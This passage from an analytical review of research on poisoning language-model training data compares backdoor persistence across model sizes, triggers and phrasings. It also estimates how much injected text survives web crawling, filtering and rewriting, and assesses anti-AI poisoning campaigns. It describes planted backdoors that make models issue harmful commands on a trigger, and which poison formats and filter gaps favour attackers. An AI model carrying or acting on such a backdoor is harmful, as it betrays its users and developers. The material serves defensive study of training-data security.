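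| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues count a test as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure makes rare misbehaviour look common. A model that issued the command in 1% of independent attempts would score about 28%. The last column is a better guide to a single encounter with the trigger. It shows that the largest model issued the command about half the time.

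Attempts at the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together. If the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a 10.9% chance on every attempt, it would succeed at least once on about 97% of prompts, but it did so on 51.9%. Some prompts set off the command repeatedly and others almost never did. Differences between training runs also contribute, as the three runs at this size scored from 24.4% to 83.5%. The three runs with 4 billion parameters were much more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

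Post-training seems to have elicited the backdoor behaviour. The success rate rose during supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models the conversation format used in the test, and then barely changed. Reinforcement learning had little opportunity to remove the behaviour. The models made roughly 32,000 attempts at the 200 tasks, but the poisoned models never issued the harmful command on ordinary command-line prompts at any stage of post-training, so there were no bad attempts to penalise.

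The second trigger was a string that practically never occurs in normal text. When Hu and colleagues put it in material attached to an unrelated task, the command appeared on only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of prompts in the three model sizes, or 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8% of single attempts. If backdoors survive because clean text never contains the trigger, this one should have survived better than the first, since ordinary text is less likely to contain it. But the tests also differed in their prompts, as the first, natural trigger came in requests to set up a system, where a command of the planted kind would fit better.

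They also tried smaller amounts of poison, in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger:

| Poison share | Documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Here a tenfold cut in the poison reduced the success rate 25-fold. The trigger still had some effect at 0.0005%, since the same tasks without it never produced the command. But 1.4% is only 14 of 1,000 prompts, and chance probably explains why it is higher than the figure for 50,000 documents. The corpus stayed the same size, so these runs show the effect of using less poison, not of adding clean data.

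The highest success rate and the lowest share come from different triggers. For the natural trigger, which reached 92.7%, Hu and colleagues tested only 250 documents in the largest model and up to 2,500 in the smaller ones, and the backdoor never worked in those runs after reinforcement learning. It therefore starts to work somewhere between a few thousand and half a million documents, a range too wide to be of much use to a developer.

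### Why the planted preference faded

In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. At a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift towards the favoured company. The two largest kept 4% and 14%, although the largest had trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest.

The absence of a trigger isn't enough to make a planted behaviour fade. A preference between companies affects ordinary conversation, so ordinary fine-tuning data might change it, while a backdoor stays inactive until it is triggered. But the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger either, and they survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

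Overlap in subject between the post-training data and the planted behaviour doesn't explain the difference well either. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on chat and safety examples that they had not chosen for any connection with the companies. Hu and colleagues used about 68,000 examples of command-line work and coding, which were much closer to what they had planted, but their backdoor survived. Survival seems to depend on whether the clean data contain the trigger or counteract the planted response. Normal examples of the same task do neither, and in the experiments with lists of numbers they strengthened a backdoor.

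In the agent experiment, the poison's effect depended heavily on how the documents were written. Some documents stated the rule linking trigger and command in ordinary prose, while others imitated conversations in which an assistant followed it. The results in the tables above come from the first kind. The largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts with stated rules, but on only 3.2% with imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that stated rules teach the model a belief it can apply in new situations, whereas imitated conversations teach a pattern of response that clean conversations overwrite.

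The preferences came from short questions and answers, which are closer to the weaker kind. But the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors of Zhang and colleagues also came from imitated chats, and they survived. Graf and colleagues compared three formats, and all of them left weaker preferences in larger models after fine-tuning. Poison without question-and-answer labels left the strongest preference in the smallest model, at 9.0 points, and none in the largest. With labels, the largest model kept 2.2 to 2.6 points, less than two questions in a test of 60. Phrasing could account for much of the gap between the two experiments, but nobody has tried planting a preference by stating it as a rule.

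The 32 attempts make the backdoor look stronger than a test of average behaviour would, but they do not explain the opposite trends, because the single-attempt rate also rises steeply with model size.

A better explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Graf and colleagues tested every model before and after fine-tuning. At a share of 0.1%, the shift before fine-tuning was about the same at all sizes, so the differences afterwards show how much of it each model kept. Hu and colleagues had no comparable baseline, because a pretrained model has not yet learned the format of the test. Their largest model may have scored highest because it learned the rule best during pretraining, rather than because it forgot less. Their results can be compared only from the end of supervised fine-tuning onwards, and over that period the success rate for the natural trigger barely changed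 at any size.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because larger models may learn a complicated rule better and still lose more of a weak preference during fine-tuning. Testing this would require measuring the backdoor before post-training in a way that doesn't depend on the conversation format, for example by comparing the probability of the harmful command with and without the trigger.

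### Separating model size from corpus size

Larger models are usually trained on more data, and the two changes may have opposite effects on how well poisoning works. Researchers can separate these effects more easily in fine-tuning, where they can give models of different sizes exactly the same data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) did this with 100 poisoned examples that made models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. A model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the planted errors as one with 770 million. In the paper's second experiment, which aimed to make the models' answers worse in general, the largest model was the least affected.

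In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, to speak ill of a politician, or to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. After five passes through the data, larger models had generally picked up more of the first two behaviours. They also tended to pick up more of the code backdoor, but that trend could have been chance.

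Google's Gemma 2 was the only family that went against the trend; its larger models learned less from the poison. Without this family, the trend was statistically significant for all three behaviours by the end of training. Bowen and colleagues suspect that the exception is related to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable. They also suggest that large models may lose their safety training more easily, rather than learn poison faster. This would explain the harmful answers but not the political slant.

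The experiments differ in what else changed as the models grew:

| Experiment | Clean data | Amount of poison | Tested | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | same for all sizes | same | right after poisoning | usually stronger |
| Zhang and colleagues | same for all sizes | same | after post-training | stronger for repeating prompts, otherwise no clear trend |
| Hu and colleagues, 0.1% share | same for all sizes | same | after post-training | much stronger |
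| Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents | grows with model | same | after post-training | no clear trend |
| Souly and colleagues, main runs | grows with model | same | after pretraining | about the same |
| Graf and colleagues | grows with model | grows with corpus | after fine-tuning | weaker |

When models of different sizes train on the same data, the larger ones mostly learn more from the poison. When the clean data grow with the model, this difference disappears or becomes hard to see. The constant number of poisoned documents in the main runs of Souly and colleagues might hide both the effect of model size and the effect of clean data. If so, a developer who trained a small model on a very large corpus would get more protection from dilution than those runs suggest.

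Training different sizes on the same corpus doesn't fully isolate model size. In the main runs of Hu and colleagues, the smallest model received about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Models forgot inserted benchmark questions more thoroughly when they trained on more tokens per parameter, so the smallest model also had the best conditions for forgetting. Large models may therefore look more susceptible partly because they trained on less clean text for their size. The models of Zhang and colleagues covered an even wider range, from 166 tokens per parameter down to 14, and most of their planted behaviours showed no clear trend with size. For gibberish, though, the attack was already so successful that there was little room for a trend.

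The smaller runs by Hu and colleagues could separate the two effects, but they are too noisy. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger had trained on 40 billion tokens. In the main runs, three models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents. They averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. The attack was therefore less successful in the main runs, even though poisoned documents were more numerous and made up a larger share of the training data. The additional clean text might have weakened the backdoor, but the 20.8% comes from a single run, so luck is at least as likely an explanation. A fair test would use 50,000 poisoned documents in both corpora and repeat each run several times.

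Bowen and colleagues warn that backdoors may become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. The claim that they become easier to plant has reasonable support when the training data stay the same. The evidence that they become harder to remove comes mainly from the sleeper-agent experiments, in which researchers fine-tuned the behaviour into the models. For behaviours planted in pretraining, the clearest measurements before and after clean post-training are of the company preferences, which weakened more in the larger models.

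## How much injected text reaches the training set

In the experiments so far, researchers chose how much poison went into the training set. A developer who enlarges a real corpus can't control this amount, because the added text may contain poison too. The dilution argument assumes the added text is clean, so the amount of poison stays fixed as the corpus grows. How realistic that assumption is depends on where the added text comes from.

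### Three ways to enlarge a corpus

Suppose a corpus of 3 trillion tokens contains 100 poisoned documents, too few for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, and a developer doubles its size:

| Source of the extra text | Poisoned documents the model trains on, counting repeats | Poison share, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| New sources without poison | 100 | half |
| More pages from an equally contaminated web | 200 | the same |
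| New clean text, plus repeats of the source that contains the poison (4.5 passes in all) | 450 | 2.25 times as large |

Only the new clean sources lower the poisoned share, and they leave all 100 poisoned documents in place. Such sources are also hard to find. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the sources of the models' 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. Common Crawl supplied 76% of them. Academic PDFs supplied another 14%. These also came from crawling the web, but mainly from academic sites, where planting text is probably harder.

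Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, for planted instructions aimed at AI systems that read the page. They confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. These instructions target AI tools that browse the web, so they are not attempts to poison training data. If the other half of the crawl is similar, the whole crawl contains about 19,000 such pages.

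The rate may not stay constant, however. The 9,676 pages came from only 285 hosts, so a crawl of different websites could easily find more or fewer such pages per million. Contamination can also grow over time, as the Pravda network's rising output suggests. The web data in *Olmo 3* ends in December 2024, more than a year before Poison Fountain began. A developer who adds recent crawls to a corpus may therefore add more poison per page than the older crawls contained.

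Developers also routinely repeat training data. Olmo 3 expanded 34 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics to 152 billion, about 4.5 passes, and 137 billion tokens of code to 409 billion. It limited repetition of any source to roughly four to seven times. It used only 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens of ordinary web text available, but repeated the pages that an automatic classifier rated highest. The number of times a model trains on a poisoned page therefore depends on the page's subject and quality score.

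In *Believe It or Not*, repeating a small set of documents planted a plausible claim about as well as using many different ones. So although a repeated document may teach less than several different ones, developers can't assume that repeats are harmless.

### How much an attacker could insert

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could make such changes. They began with image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, so the images can change after the list is published. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images, would have cost $60.

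An attack can succeed by changing a very small share of the training data. In a simulation on their own copy of one dataset, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The resulting model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of cases.

Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, which preserve whatever an article contained at that moment, even if an editor corrected it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. They based this on records of how quickly editors had reverted past edits and when each article entered a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

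Carlini and colleagues made no edits, so nobody has tested these figures. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, which would probably keep a real attacker far below 6.5%. On the other hand, the estimate allows only one attempt per article. The researchers also searched two of the image datasets for signs of existing tampering and found none.

The data pool for Olmo 3 contains 6.67 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Altering 6.5% of them would poison about 430,000 documents, or only 0.004% of the pool. Such an attack would seem negligible as a share of the pool, despite the alarming number of poisoned documents.

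Most training text comes from ordinary web pages, where filters remove most of what a crawler collects. Graf and colleagues therefore estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page would end up in a training set:

| Condition | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | Many sections require an account or have moderators |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | One extraction program |
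| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | One developer's filters |
| All of these | about 0.13% | No tests on live websites |

The 3.4% is an upper limit. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections seemed to accept comments from people without an account. If the same fraction applied here, the final estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Spam protection and human moderators would lower it further, but stored copies of pages don't show whether a site has them.

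To get the 71.9% figure, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in stored pages with short planted texts and ran the extraction program. They also looked for another kind of outside content, text adverts, and found none in more than a million advertising slots in the stored pages, because the adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code.

The 5.5% is the share of pages that passed all three filters. Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Each filter is applied to the whole page, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the text around it. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a model improve the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival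 rate did not rise significantly.

All the filters came from the open pipeline behind Olmo 3, and another developer's filters could give a very different result. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compares three other public pipelines, which kept between 0.2% and 15.3% of a sample of raw crawl pages. Replacing the 5.5% with those rates would give an overall estimate of about 0.005% to 0.4%. Commercial developers don't publish their filters, so their rates could lie outside this range.

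Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to the Olmo 3 pool (0.067%). But 0.13% is the chance of success per page tried, so the comparison holds only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. They also calculate that getting 250 documents into the final corpus would mean trying between 100,000 and a million pages. That number depends on the success rate, not the size of the corpus, so if 250 documents are enough at any corpus size, collecting more text does not make the attacker's job harder.

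### What curation does that dilution does not

Curation (selecting and cleaning the data) can remove some poisoned documents from the corpus, whereas dilution leaves them all in. For Olmo 3, filters cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original number.

If this process had removed poisoned and clean text at the same rate, the poisoned share would have stayed the same, but a thousand poisoned pages would have become 38. Discarding text at random can therefore work better than adding clean text against a backdoor that needs a certain number of poisoned documents.

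Deduplication removes copies, so it works well against anyone who publishes the same text many times. One website in *Anti-AI in the Wild* served crawlers a small set of junk pages at many addresses, and its 179 captures in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain generates a new document for each request, and its 14 captures were all different. An attacker with a language model can easily produce varied text, so deduplication mainly protects against careless attackers and republished articles.

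Quality filters look for signs of bad writing or broken formatting, which carefully made poison lacks. About two-thirds of the manually checked Poison Fountain code documents contained errors such as broken logic or calls to nonexistent functions. A public code-filtering pipeline still kept 93.6% of the project's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Errors were almost as common after filtering as before.

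The results for Poison Fountain's prose varied much more:

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain prose kept | Raw crawl pages kept | Effect on poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% | roughly halved |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% | 1.5 times as large |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 3.3 times as large |

Filtering would reduce the number of poisoned documents, but in two of the three pipelines it would increase their share of the corpus. This comparison makes the filters look slightly worse than they are, because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English and the pipelines discard other languages. But the filters removed poisoned documents mostly because they looked like technical documentation, and they removed genuine documentation even more often.

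Provenance checks examine where a text came from and whether it has changed. After Carlini and colleagues reported their findings, six image datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the file does. Checking hashes reliably detects a swapped image, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched the originals.

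A general web crawl has no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting information only if it appears on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. That might stop an individual, but the Pravda network already had 370 sites. Graf and colleagues propose treating readers' comments separately from the main text, which would be simpler and would block the route they studied.

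**Rewriting** changes the text itself. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages to improve their style. Graf and colleagues tried this on about 250 to 310 pages for each kind of poison, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Pages that still had it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
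| A repeated prompt after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting was most effective against trigger-based poison, which clean data counteracts least. A strange phrase followed by nonsense looks like an error, so the paraphrasing model usually dropped it. The harmful answers' content survived on 70.0% of pages, but mostly without the trigger. The model had nothing to correct in claims written in fluent English, and about two-thirds of them survived, though accurate text on the same subject could still counteract them.

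These results come from one model and one prompt. Graf and colleagues did not test documents that state a backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, which Hu and colleagues used to plant their most persistent backdoor. Rewriting also protects only the text a developer applies it to.

### Small datasets near the end of training

A fixed amount of poisoned text makes up the largest share of the small datasets that developers use late in training. After pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, Olmo 3 trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected web text, maths and code problems, and questions with answers. 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They would make up 0.000007% of the pretraining data but 0.0004% of the later dataset, a share about 59 times as large.

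*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of models, describes a similar pattern, with late-stage mixtures of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, many of them synthetic. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the percentage of each source that the developers used, where 400% means they used the whole source four times.

Developers also choose these datasets for their influence. *Olmo 3* recommends saving valuable sources that are too small to matter in pretraining for this stage. A poisoned set of questions and answers could therefore get far more weight here than it would among trillions of tokens of web text. It would also arrive late, when less training remains to overwrite it. In the Hubble experiments, text confined to the last quarter of training was memorised more strongly than the same text spread throughout.

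Some factors help the developer. There are fewer sources, so people can inspect them more closely, and an anonymous web page has to pass stricter filters to be included. The learning rate has also fallen by then (to about a tenth of its peak by the end of Olmo 3's pretraining), so each document changes the model less. Nobody seems to have measured how these effects balance for a fixed number of poisoned documents.

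### The campaigns to spoil training data

In 2026 several groups set out to test the fixed-output premise in practice. Poison Fountain relies on website owners to pass on its faulty text and code. It says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement.

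Little text from anti-AI tools has reached public archives so far. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traces 564 distinct documents that Common Crawl stored between January and June 2026 to these tools: 495 came from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a similar maze on a blogger's website, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The study also found one Poison Fountain site run by somebody else, but Common Crawl had no record of it.

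At 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, 564 documents amount to two or three per 100 million. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could check only sites that people had mentioned on Reddit. Filters would then remove most of the maze pages. The public text pipelines kept 3.0% to 6.1% of the stored Nepenthes pages, which would leave 15 to 30 of the 495. The single maze page in FineWeb fits these rates, since its crawl had captured 34 such pages and FineWeb's filters keep about 3%, or about one page.

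Although 564 is more than 250, these documents don't all train a model to give the same response to a trigger. They contain random junk and many unrelated mistakes, intended to make models worse in general. That kind of damage depends most on the poisoned share of the training data, so dilution works best against it, and the campaigners would need vastly more text to cause it.

They may also have fewer active supporters than the publicity suggests. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed in the study's Reddit communities involved data poisoning, and Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own forum. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes another Reddit group with 46,000 followers, but following a group takes much less effort than running a website for crawlers.

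The most visible success in that article is a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that contained the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. These summaries draw on live search results, so the error may not have come from training.

There is no direct evidence yet that injected text has affected training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did not train a model on the output it collected, and none of these reports identifies a released model that injected text made worse. An effect seems most likely in code, because the filters remove very little of Poison Fountain's code. If someone uploaded enough of it to public repositories, its errors could make up a noticeable share of the examples for a rarely used programming library, even if they remained a negligible share of all code.
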